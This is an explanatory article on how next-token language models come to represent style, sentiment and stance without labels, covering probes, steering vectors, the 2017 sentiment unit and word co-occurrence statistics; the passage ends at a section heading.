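# How language models come to represent style, stance and other concepts that nobody labelled

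## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

A language model is a computer program that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Developers first train these models on enormous collections of text, mostly from the internet, with the actual next token as the only target. The training signal has no labels such as "formal", "angry" or "conservative". Yet the finished model continues a solicitor's letter in legal English and a text message in slang. It can usually identify which of two editorials leans to the right, and it can rewrite either one to lean the other way.

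Researchers have also found such properties inside the models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists experiments that recover the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, and a liberal or conservative perspective from the numbers a model computes while reading. In an early case, researchers at OpenAI were surprised to find that a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had learned to represent sentiment (*Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, 2017). *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong et al., 2025) still described the way such representations arise as largely unexplored.

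The fact that needs explaining is fairly modest: the internal states of next-token models contain information about style, among a great deal else. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) uses 96 datasets to measure how well a numerical summary of a text captures its style. Raw internal states from next-token models scored between 33 and 37 out of 100, about the same as a plain count of words like "the" and "of", while the best systems built for style reached 51. Part of the gap comes from the test, because most of its tasks compare whole summaries, so a style signal that is small beside the topic counts for little. The largest next-token model tested also had only about four billion parameters. Even so, on the tasks that train a classifier to pick out stylistic features, the next-token models did worse than simple counts of short word sequences.

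### What the training signal contains

If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss at that position is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8 and 10 bits for 1/1024. Training averages this loss over a batch of text, changes every adjustable number in the model slightly in the direction that lowers the average, then repeats with new text.

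Suppose a letter so far reads "We regret to" and the next word is "inform". The model's loss on that word is 4 bits if it gave "inform" a probability of 1/16, but only 1 bit if it gave 1/2. Training can favour a computation that tells formal letters from casual ones only through reductions in loss like this 3-bit one, because nothing else in the training signal concerns formality.

Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers, and the list passes through a stack of layers, often thirty or more. Every layer reads the lists at its own and earlier positions, computes something, and adds the result to the running total. The list at a given layer and position is what researchers call the activations. After the last layer the model compares the final list with a stored list for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying entry by entry and summing, and turns the resulting scores into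 probabilities. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, slightly simplified:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here x is the text so far, f(x) is its final list of activations, g(y) is the stored list for token y, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Two texts with similar likely next tokens can therefore have similar final activations. This might seem to solve the puzzle, because formal texts have similar continuations and so end up close together.

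A long context almost never occurs twice. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) points out that the data therefore pair each context with just one next token. It also points out that, under existing theory, if every input has one correct answer and all answers are equally common, training to completion should push inputs with different answers equally far apart, whatever the inputs mean. Yet language models clearly retain information about meaning. After "Mary broke the", their activations reflect that the next word should name a rigid, inanimate, medium-sized thing.

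To see how this could happen, the three researchers trained small models on invented languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs combined an arbitrary number, a variety of colour and a variety of shape. The correct answer was a single token such as RED_CIRCLE, and nothing in the training signal linked that token to RED_SQUARE. The models still grouped red things together early in training. Much later, the grouping faded towards the equal spacing that theory predicts, most clearly in the larger models. These toy languages are very different from English, but developers train large models on most of their text only a few times, so the early phase is probably the better comparison for large models.

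### Concepts, styles and stances

A concept is a property of a text that people can name, such as formality, sentiment or political stance. Style covers the concepts that concern how something is said. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues open *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* with an example. During the pandemic a humorist posted that, on a video call with his advisor, "the grad student feels like the victim of a home invasion". GPT-5.2 rewrote this in the manner of Wikipedia as "the graduate student experiences the interaction as an intrusion into his private living space". The two sentences report the same event in different styles, although the rewrite loses the joke and a little content, since a home invasion is a crime and an intrusion need not be. Wegmann and colleagues allow for this by defining style as distinctive patterns of language that do not chiefly measure meaning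 but may correlate with it. They also note that engineers often count sentiment as a style. It seems clearer to keep the two apart, since a reviewer who hated a film can say so formally or casually.

Stance is the attitude or position that a text takes towards its subject. "The council was right to close the road" and "The council was wrong to close the road" take opposite stances in the same style. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the term through several disciplines and treats stance as the public expression of a position on a specific target, which may differ from what the writer privately thinks. The sentence "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), is negative in tone but supports the policy. Readers also infer support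 for one politician from scorn for a rival. Counting pleasant and unpleasant words will therefore often get stance wrong, and a model that tracks stance has to combine words across a passage.

A label is an explicit mark used in training to show the model which concept applies to a text, such as the letter F beside every formal email in a spreadsheet. Metadata is information about a document that is not part of its text, such as its web address.

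A latent variable is an unobserved cause, such as the writer's style, that affects many of the observed words. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a latent variable whose values people can interpret (past or present tense, positive or negative sentiment), and Liu and colleagues' theory also equates concepts with latent variables. This is convenient for the mathematics, but it assumes that each concept corresponds to a single cause, and people can name properties that don't. For example, "conservative" covers views on tax, religion and hunting that need not share a cause, and only experiments can show whether a given model represents them with one variable or several.

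### Directions, probes and steering vectors

Suppose a model's activations at some layer have just two entries, rather than the thousands in a real model. Two casual texts give (1, 1) and (2, 1), and two formal texts give (4, 3) and (5, 3). The casual average is (1.5, 1) and the formal average is (4.5, 3). Subtracting the casual average from the formal average gives (3, 2), an arrow that points from casual to formal. A direction is a fixed arrow of this kind in the space of activations.

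We measure how far a text lies along the arrow by multiplying entry by entry and adding, which gives 3a + 2b. The casual texts score 5 and 8, and the formal ones 18 and 21. Adding a cut-off at 13, halfway between the two averages, turns this into a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from the activations. A new text at (4, 2) scores 16, so the probe classes it as formal. The researcher needed the labels to find the arrow but never gave them to the model.

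The same arrow can serve as a steering vector, which a researcher adds to the activations while the model writes. If h stands for the activations, v for the vector and α for the steering strength, the new activations are h + αv. With α = 1, the casual text at (1, 1) moves to (4, 3), the position of one of the formal texts. If the later layers react to that position as they normally do, the continuation should turn formal. The claim that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis.

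### Three senses of "the model represents formality"

The least demanding sense is that formality is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it off the activations. This shows only that the information is present. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could do this, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Probes can also succeed by memorising which words go with which answer. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its score from the first probe's.

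A stronger claim is that the model uses formality, meaning that its later layers draw on the information when they make ordinary predictions. Suppose the later layers in the two-number example multiply b by zero. A probe on b alone would still sort all four texts perfectly (1 for casual, 3 for formal), but b would not affect any prediction. One way to test whether the model uses the information is to delete it and see whether the predictions change.

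One can also claim that formality is steerable, meaning that changing it inside the model changes the output as expected. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a similar test for grammatical number. A researcher finds what looks like its representation at the word "these", edits it from plural to singular, and checks whether "apple" becomes likelier than "apples". If it does, that is good evidence that the model uses the representation, but not quite proof. Changes in b might have no effect on the later layers within the range of values found in real text, and affect them only when a researcher raises b above 10. The vector would then steer the model through a mechanism that ordinary text never activates.

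These gaps turn up in real models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for true and false statements into components and deletes them from the model. Deleting components chosen for both their match to the probe's direction and how active they were changed the model's behaviour only 17.6% of the time. Deleting those chosen for their match alone changed it about a third as often. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, searched a range of directions for sentiment and truthfulness in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that read the concept best was not the one that steered best. The best steering directions were closer to the plain difference between the averages, like (3, 2) above. The two can differ because a good reading direction gives less weight to any number that varies widely among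 texts of the same class, since that variation blurs the boundary between classes, but the variation is no reason to leave the number out when steering.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a gap in the other direction. In one Llama model, adding a vector for the task "name this country's capital" produced the right answer 88% of the time. But when the experimenters applied the model's own output layer to an intermediate layer, the right answer ranked in the top ten only 5.6% of the time. This is a stricter test of decodability than a purpose-built probe, which might well have found the answer.

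Lee and colleagues argue that much of the literature conflates how a representation forms with how it is used, and that a claim about either means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the set of texts. That seems right. Philosophers often also require that a representation be capable of being wrong, which experimenters seldom test. For example, a model that represents sincerity should sometimes represent a sarcastic remark as sincere and respond as if it were.

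### Three questions, and who answers which

The question of how models come to represent style contains three questions, which can have different answers. The first is why a model learns the concept at all. The second is why the concept takes a simple form, such as a direction, when the model could scramble it across thousands of numbers and predict just as well. The third is why anyone can adjust the concept, given that changing a direction it can be read from may not affect the model's output.

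There is some direct evidence that the loss acts on concepts as a model learns. Wang and colleagues followed two small models through training and measured how much of the loss's sensitivity lay along the directions for 12 properties of words and grammar. For 11 of the properties in one model and 9 in the other, this sensitivity reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in the property's decodability. Style and stance were not among the properties, so extending the result to them is a guess, though a natural one.

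Three explanations compete, and they do not exclude one another.

- **Co-occurrence:** words that mark a concept keep company with one another, so a model that fits the statistics of which words appear together picks up the concept with them. This answers the question of learning, and its defenders extend it to the question of form.
- **Inference:** a writer's style and views affect many words at once, so a model predicts better if it works out from the words so far how the text came about. This also answers the question of learning. It has something to offer on form as well, because independent pieces of evidence about the writer add up once they are in logarithms, and adding up is what directions are good at.
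- **Labels after all:** training text is full of explicit marks, such as star ratings, bylines and replies that call a post sarcastic, so the concepts did come with labels. This answers the question of learning by denying the premise of the puzzle, and it would help to explain why a user can ask for a style by name.

The three explanations help least with the question of adjustment, because they concern what information the activations come to hold, while steering depends on what the later layers do with it. The inference view extends to steering most naturally. If the later layers take the writer's style from one place, writing a different value there should change everything downstream. But the effect of adding a steering vector varies with the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this effect for 50 concepts in four families of models. It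 shrank by 84% where the rest of the network was insensitive to movement along the vector's direction, and by 95% where the context left little room to make the concept's words more likely. In some contexts the same vector made those words less likely.

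## The 2017 sentiment unit

In the mid-2010s several research groups tried to build general-purpose numerical summaries of sentences from unlabelled text. Systems trained on labelled examples of a single task still did better, even with only a few thousand examples. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever of OpenAI suspected that the networks were too small and had trained on the wrong kind of text. One prominent system had trained on books, while many of the tests used film and product reviews. So the researchers trained a large network on reviews.

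The training data was 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes. In English text, a byte nearly always holds one character. The network's only task was to predict the next byte, and it was far from clear that such a low-level task would lead to anything as abstract as sentiment.

The network was recurrent, meaning it kept a single list of 4,096 numbers, called units, and updated the list after every byte. It could not look back at earlier text, so any information that would help later had to stay in the list. Training went through the reviews once and took a month on four graphics cards. The final loss was 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to always giving the correct byte a probability of about 0.46. Spreading the probability evenly over all 256 possible bytes would give a loss of 8 bits.

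### How a sparse probe exposed one unit

To find out what the 4,096 numbers contained, the researchers ran the network over labelled reviews, saved the numbers at the end of each review, and trained a probe on them. The training included an L1 penalty on the total size of the probe's weights, which pushes a unit's weight to exactly zero if the unit contributes little. OpenAI reported that the probe used surprisingly few units. When the researchers looked into this, they found one unit that tracked sentiment on its own.

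The probe on all the units reached 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews that people had marked as positive or negative. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. The probe needed 232 labelled sentences to match that combination, which had used 6,920.

The researchers then tested the unit on longer film reviews from the IMDB website. Its final value was usually high for positive reviews and low for negative ones, with a clear gap between the two groups. A cut-off on this value classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

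The unit's value also changed in sensible ways as a review went on. Words like "best" and "horrendous" moved it sharply. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral.

### Reviews written with the unit fixed

A language model can also generate text by repeatedly choosing the next byte from its own predictions. Radford and colleagues had the network generate reviews while they held the sentiment unit fixed at +1 or −1. At +1 it produced "Best hammock ever!" and a recommendation for well-fitting trousers. At −1 it produced a complaint about a package that arrived blank, which included the sentence "A waste of time and money."

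All the negative reviews contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones. One began "Great little item" before complaining about how hard it was to fit to a crib. The researchers attributed this to the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. It is also possible that unhappy customers often praise something about a product, in which case the network was imitating them correctly. The paper prints about ten of these samples and gives no success rate, so it shows that the unit affects the writing but not how reliably.

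### Why sentiment?

Radford and colleagues called this an open question. They guessed that sentiment is such an important part of a review that knowing it helps to predict the rest. They compared their unit to ones earlier researchers found in similar networks, which tracked the position in a line or whether the text was inside quotation marks. Amazon reviewers also give star ratings, and some repeat them in the text, so these labels may have played a part.

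If the guess is right, what a network learns should depend on what it reads. The results on four standard tests fit this fairly well:

| Test | Task | Review network | Best earlier system compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Positive or negative | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Customer reviews | Positive or negative | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| Subjectivity | Opinion or factual statement | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Opinion polarity | Positive or negative phrases, mostly from news | 88.5% | 93.3% |

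In the last row, the task is again to tell positive text from negative, but the text no longer comes from reviews, and the network's advantage disappears.

The researchers also tried 598,000 reviews from Yelp, a website where people rate restaurants and other local businesses. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples. Training the probe on the full dataset added little more than one percentage point, and the final 95.22% was slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that used only counts of short word sequences. Yelp reviewers care about hospitality and atmosphere, which rarely come up in the product reviews used to train the network. But Radford and colleagues also thought that the network was losing information from the early parts of long reviews, and that a simple probe would stop improving anyway, so the Yelp result is weaker evidence about the effect of the training data.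 They did not run the direct test, which would have been to train the same network on books and look for the unit again.

### How much sentiment was outside the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, retrained the network from scratch and again found a unit that strongly predicted sentiment, although in their network low values indicated positive sentiment. This makes it unlikely that the original unit was a fluke of one training run.

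They then went back to the original network, removed the sentiment unit from the list and trained a new probe on the other 4,095. Accuracy on the Stanford sentences was 91.87%, against 91.76% with the unit included. The unit alone got 88.52%, and a random selection of 100 units usually did better than that. The claim that almost all the information was in one number therefore needs correcting. The other units added little to the sentiment unit, at least on long reviews, but the sentiment unit also added little to the others, because the network stored much the same information twice. (Since Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the probe each time, their experiment shows what was decodable, not which copy the network used.)

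They also found that the final list depended heavily on the last few words. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence cut the full probe's accuracy to 52.17%, barely better than guessing. When they averaged the list over the whole sentence instead, accuracy stayed at 89.13%. The 2017 network was tracking the sentiment of the most recent words more than that of the whole text.

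### From a unit to a direction

A unit is a single entry in the activations, whereas a direction can combine many entries, like the 3a + 2b that measured formality. Every unit is also a direction, with a weight of zero on all the other entries. Most directions combine several entries, so a researcher who checks the entries one at a time can miss them.

Radford and colleagues suggested that the design of their network may have favoured single units. At every step, the network multiplies each entry in its list of stored values by a separate gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value is kept. If the list is (3, 2) and the gates are 1 and 0, the list becomes (3, 0). A sentiment value stored in the first entry is still 3, but one stored as the sum of the two entries has dropped from 5 to 3. Information that has to last for hundreds of bytes is easier to keep in one entry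 because only one gate has to stay near 1.

Almost all well-known language models today are transformers, the layered design described earlier, whose running total has no such gates. In principle, one could rotate the whole space of activations, adjust the layers to match, and get exactly the same predictions, but a concept that had been in one entry would now be spread over thousands. There is therefore little reason to expect a sentiment unit in a transformer. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a sentiment direction in transformers, and its weights were spread over many entries, as they had expected.

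### Testing the direction in transformers

The published version of their study, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), used GPT-2 and Pythia, two model families trained only to predict the next token, and repeated parts of the work on several others. The researchers wrote template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with either positive or negative words in the gaps. They used five methods to find a sentiment direction in the activations at the adjective. These included subtracting the negative average from the positive average, training a probe, and splitting the adjectives into two clusters without using labels. In the most elaborate method, they swapped values between a positive and a negative review and searched for the direction along which the swap changed the prediction most.

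In the largest Pythia model they studied closely, the five methods found broadly similar sentiment directions. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.70 to almost 1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Agreement was lower in some other models (0.30 for one pair of methods in StableLM), so the sentiment direction depends partly on the method used to find it.

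The direction also responded to context, which a fixed list of pleasant and unpleasant words could not do. In "You never fail", GPT-2 first represented the word "fail" as negative, then as positive a few layers later. One of the directions changed sign in this way in 96% of 27 test cases with negation.

To test whether the models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of reviews with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activations that lay along it. With the direction from the elaborate search, this reversed the prediction for every template review. On 460 pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, that direction reversed 53.5%, against 0.6% for a random direction, even though it was learned from only a few dozen adjectives. The probe's direction reversed only 16.8% of the Stanford pairs, and the clustering direction 14.8%. The gap resembles the one that Sadeghi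 and Becker found between reading and steering directions.

Tigges and colleagues also let the search use two or three dimensions instead of one. This made no real difference on the template reviews and lowered the success rate on the Stanford pairs to 49.0% and 39.4%. These results suggest that the part of sentiment that carries over to new text is close to one-dimensional.

Deleting the direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62% on Stanford sentences that the model had originally classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Deleting random directions lowered it by less than one percentage point. On full-length film reviews, deleting the sentiment direction lowered accuracy to 57%. Nothing was retrained after these deletions, so unlike the experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest, they show that the model relied on the deleted direction.

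Deleting the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half the drop caused by deleting it everywhere. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have been collecting the sentiment of the preceding words there. The 2017 unit may have done something similar when it made its larger adjustment at the end of a sentence.

The researchers could also use the direction to steer GPT-2. As they added larger negative multiples of it to the model's activations, the model's continuations of a glowing review became more hostile but stayed at least partly coherent.

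Two parts of the 2017 result therefore hold for transformers. Next-token training is enough for a model to learn sentiment, and researchers can change the model's output by changing its sentiment activations. The use of a single unit for sentiment seems specific to the older design.

### Sentiment in newer models

Researchers have since found similar directions in much larger models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then averaged the model's activations for each emotion (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). van der Ben, Baur and colleagues repeated this with two small open models (*Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, 2026). In all three models, the emotions varied most along a direction that correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The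 correlation was 0.81 in Claude, and it peaked at 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B.

Claude's emotion directions depend on more than emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, and activations along these directions shifted as the dose became dangerous. But all three models had also been trained as chat assistants, so GPT-2 and Pythia remain the better evidence for what next-token training does by itself.

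Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a pleasantness direction from about 50 short paragraphs for each of nine emotions, without marking any of them as positive or negative. Deleting this direction lowered accuracy on the Stanford sentences from 88.0% to 82.5% in a Llama model and from 87.6% to 50.5% in Qwen3-8B. Deleting random directions had almost no effect. Adding the direction during writing steered the Llama and Mistral models but failed in Gemma and Qwen, even though Qwen3-8B relied on it more than any other model in the deletion test. Sentiment is thus less generally adjustable than the 2017 experiment suggested.

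The direction also appears at different depths in different models. Van der Ben and colleagues found it in the first half of Gemma's layers, after which it largely faded, while in Apertus it emerged only in the second half. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, compared messages about getting into a PhD programme with messages about being turned down. In three small models, bad news had its greatest effect on the output through early layers and good news through middle or later ones. This might mean that positive and negative sentiment involve partly separate computations. However, Venkatesh counted words such as "okay", "noted" and "fine" as negative responses, so the experiment may have measured warmth more than sentiment. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) describes emotional directions as "distributed and redundant". That description also fits what Donnelly and Roegiest found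 in the 2017 network.

A single direction may also be too simple a description of how models represent sentiment. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write good and bad versions of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation. Each version was written in four tones and for four audiences, which gave 3,536 texts. For every matching pair, they subtracted the bad version's activations from the good version's. In each of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, averages of these differences over many pairs pointed in almost exactly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. But removing this shared direction from the difference for a typical single pair left 83% to 91% of its length.

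Some of that remainder must come from the wording of particular events, but some of it followed the tone and the audience well above chance. When Du and colleagues added the tone part to Llama's activations, blind judges found the steered text a better match for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment. In these models, the change from formal praise to a formal complaint is partly different from the change from casual praise to a casual complaint, and a single number can't record that difference.

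## The view that word co-occurrence already contains the concepts

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris argued that differences in meaning between words go along with differences in where the words occur. Three years later J. R. Firth wrote that you know a word by "the company it keeps". The simplest of the three explanations builds on this idea, which is called the distributional hypothesis. People who write "furthermore" also tend to write "regarding", and people who write "gonna" tend to write "yeah". A table of which words occur together therefore already contains the difference between formal and casual writing.

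### Measuring the company a word keeps

To build such a table, one counts how often each pair of words falls within a short stretch of text, say sixteen words. The raw counts are misleading, because "the" occurs near everything. In 1990 Church and Hanks therefore proposed comparing each count with what chance would produce. Their measure is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

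Here p(x) is the share of all words that are x, and p(x, y) is the share of all nearby pairs that consist of x and y. If two words each account for one word in a thousand, chance alone would put them together in one of every million nearby pairs. If they appear together in four of every million, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is log 4. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means they do so less often.

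A table for 25,000 words has 625 million entries. Word vectors compress it by giving each word a list of a few hundred numbers. The numbers are chosen so that multiplying two words' lists position by position and adding the products gives approximately the table's entry for that pair. The vectors contain too few numbers to store every entry separately, so they can approximate the table well only by capturing patterns that many words share.

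Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, does this without building the table. In its best-known version, it learns to tell real pairs of nearby words from fakes. Training adds k fakes for every real pair, each made by replacing one of the two words with a randomly drawn word. Among N real pairs, the pair (x, y) turns up about N·p(x, y) times, and among the kN fakes it turns up about kN·p(x)p(y) times, so the odds that an example of the pair is real are p(x, y) / (k·p(x)p(y)). Word2vec does best when the product of the two vectors equals the logarithm of these odds, which is PMI(x, y) − log k. So word2vec compresses the PMI table, shifted by a constant. Levy and Goldberg proved this in 2014, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) builds on their result. GloVe, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2014,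 starts from the counts instead. It fits the products to the logarithm of each count, minus a number for each word. Subtracting that number has roughly the same effect as dividing by the word's frequency.

### Sorting four words by formality

Suppose half of all writers are formal and half are casual, and both groups write the same amount. Formal writers use "furthermore" and "regarding" at 1.6 times the average rate, and casual writers use them at 0.4 times the average rate. The rates are reversed for "gonna" and "yeah". Apart from this, each writer chooses words independently.

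In formal texts, "furthermore" and "regarding" occur together at 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 times the chance rate. In casual texts they do so at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 times the chance rate. The average is 1.36. For "furthermore" and "gonna" the figure is 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 in both groups. Subtracting 1 from each ratio leaves the excess over chance:

| | furthermore | regarding | gonna | yeah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
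| furthermore | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| regarding | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| gonna | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| yeah | −0.36 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

This is 0.36 times a table of plus and minus ones. If we score the words 1, 1, −1 and −1, multiply each row by the scores and add up, the first two rows give 1.44 and the last two give −1.44, which are the original scores times 1.44. A list of scores that keeps its proportions like this is called an eigenvector of the table, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. Any list at right angles to this one, such as 1, 1, 1, 1, gives zero. The leading eigenvector therefore separates the formal words from the casual ones, although the calculation used only counts. It also compresses the table, since we can give each formal word the number 0.6 and each casual word −0.6, then multiply the numbers in pairs to reproduce all sixteen entries.

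The scores −1, −1, 1, 1 would have worked just as well. The calculation finds the dividing line, but a person has to look at the words to see which side is formal. It also finds formality first only because nothing else varies in the example. In real text, topic, dialect and many other things vary too, so formality may not come first.

### Formality in blogs and fiction

Brooke, Wang and Hirst (2010), in *Automatic Acquisition of Lexical Formality*, ran a similar calculation on 7.5 million blog posts. They recorded which words appeared in which posts and compressed this table to 20 numbers per word. They then judged each word's formality by comparing it with 105 formal words such as "moreover" and 138 informal ones such as "wuss". When they classified each of these example words by comparing it with the others, they got 93.0% right. On 399 pairs of near-synonyms from a guide for writers,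 such as "determine" and "ascertain", their method picked the more formal word 81.9% of the time, compared with 63.7% for picking the longer one.

In other tests, Brooke and colleagues could discard most of their example words at random without getting worse results. So the examples probably did little more than show which end of the scale was formal, as in the four-word case. Accuracy on the near-synonyms was also highest when fairly few numbers represented each word. The researchers explain this by the fact that formality is among the first dimensions to emerge from collections that mix different kinds of writing.

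The choice of which nearby words to count as context makes a large difference. Akama, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Style-sensitive Word Vectors*, trained word2vec on about 30 million lines spoken by characters in Japanese stories. They then compared the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words were in style. The correlation was 0.12 when the context was only the five words on either side, 0.37 when it was the character's whole utterance, and 0.56 when it was the whole utterance without those nearest words. Dropping the nearest words made the vectors worse at capturing grammar and meaning. In the version that kept style apart from grammar, an archaic word for "I" that samurai use in fiction ended up close to an archaic form of "be".

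This makes sense if nearby words mostly reflect grammar and meaning, while a speaker's style stays the same for the whole utterance. But the topic stays the same too, and the same version also put "Santa" next to "reindeer". Counting distant words therefore mixes style with topic, and the counts alone can't be used to separate them.

### Word arithmetic

Word2vec became famous because its vectors seemed to allow arithmetic with meanings. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this with a model much like the four-word example, except that each word has several yes-or-no attributes. Each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio by its own factor.

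The words "mother", "mum", "father" and "dad" differ in formality and gender. If each attribute multiplies the chance rate of co-occurrence by 1.36 when two words agree on it and by 0.64 when they differ, "mother" occurs with another formal, female word at 1.36 × 1.36 = 1.85 times the chance rate, and with "dad" at 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 times.

PMI takes the logarithm, which turns these products into sums. Since log 1.36 is 0.31 and log 0.64 is −0.45, each attribute adds either 0.38 or −0.38 to the PMI, apart from a constant of −0.07 that affects every pair equally. Two numbers per word are enough to reproduce this, one for each attribute (0.61 squared is about 0.38):

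- mother: (0.61, 0.61)
- mum: (−0.61, 0.61)
- father: (0.61, −0.61)
- dad: (−0.61, −0.61)

"Mother" − "mum" + "dad" equals (0.61, −0.61), which is exactly the vector for "father". The difference between the casual and formal words is the same for both parents because gender affects a separate number.

The logarithm matters because, if one compresses the ratios themselves, multiplying the two factors creates a third number for each word, 0.36 for "mother" and "dad" and −0.36 for "father" and "mum". Mother − mum + dad then has 1.08 as its third number, while "father" has −0.36, so the result is closer to "mother" and "dad" than to "father". When Korchinski and colleagues built vectors for 10,000 words from Wikipedia, the logarithms did better than the raw ratios, as the theory predicts.

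A real language lacks words for most combinations of attributes. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the researchers kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added random noise to the table, and the arithmetic still worked very well. They acknowledge that the model greatly simplifies language. Words like "bank" have several meanings, and some attributes apply only within a category. The model also assumes that attributes act independently, which is doubtful for formality, since legal topics come with formal language.

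In 2020 Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed from the training text every sentence that contained both members of a pair such as "king" and "queen", for all the pairs in the relation. The arithmetic still worked. Korchinski and colleagues got their most useful result for the co-occurrence view from a similar test. They set the entries for such pairs in the Wikipedia table to zero and also found very little loss.

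This is easy to explain in their model, which has 8 attributes and therefore 256 words and a table of 65,536 entries. Each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so the deletion affects 256 entries, or 0.4% of the table. The other entries in the rows for "mother" and "father" still differ in the usual way. This matters for style because formal and casual words for the same thing seldom appear in the same text, and the arrow from "mum" to "mother" does not depend on the two words appearing together.

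### Months in a circle

Formality and gender were either-or attributes in these examples, but the same approach works for concepts that vary continuously. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) apply it to the months of the year in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. On Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. January occurs most often with December and February and least often with the months around July, and the other months follow the same pattern, shifted along the calendar.

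When each row of a table is the previous row shifted by one place, the eigenvectors are always waves. The slowest waves rise and fall once a year. They come in a pair, a cosine and a sine, and in this table they have the largest eigenvalues. If month number m gets the two numbers cos(30° × m) and sin(30° × m), the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order. The researchers found this circle both in word vectors built from Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. (A circle needs two dimensions, so the months are an exception to the idea that a model represents each concept as a single direction.)

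Historical years, which do not repeat, form an open curve for much the same reason. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that co-occurrence no longer depends simply on the interval between years. The shape therefore follows the statistics of the text even where they do not match the regular passage of time.

Karkada and colleagues then removed the information about which months occur together by setting all those entries in the table to the chance level. Vectors built from the rest of the table still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. They left out "May" because its other meaning distorts its vector. The order survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August" than with "December". The circle also came back when the table contained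 just the months and ten strongly seasonal words. It did not come back when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words.

The mathematics is the same as for the four words, except that the season replaces the writer's style. People use each seasonal word more than average at some time of year, and averaging over the year produces the table. Formality affects a large part of the vocabulary, so by the same argument it should be just as robust. However, the researchers removed the entries for word vectors, not for a language model. The claim that Gemma's circle has the same origin is based on how closely the two circles resemble each other.

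### From word pairs to next tokens

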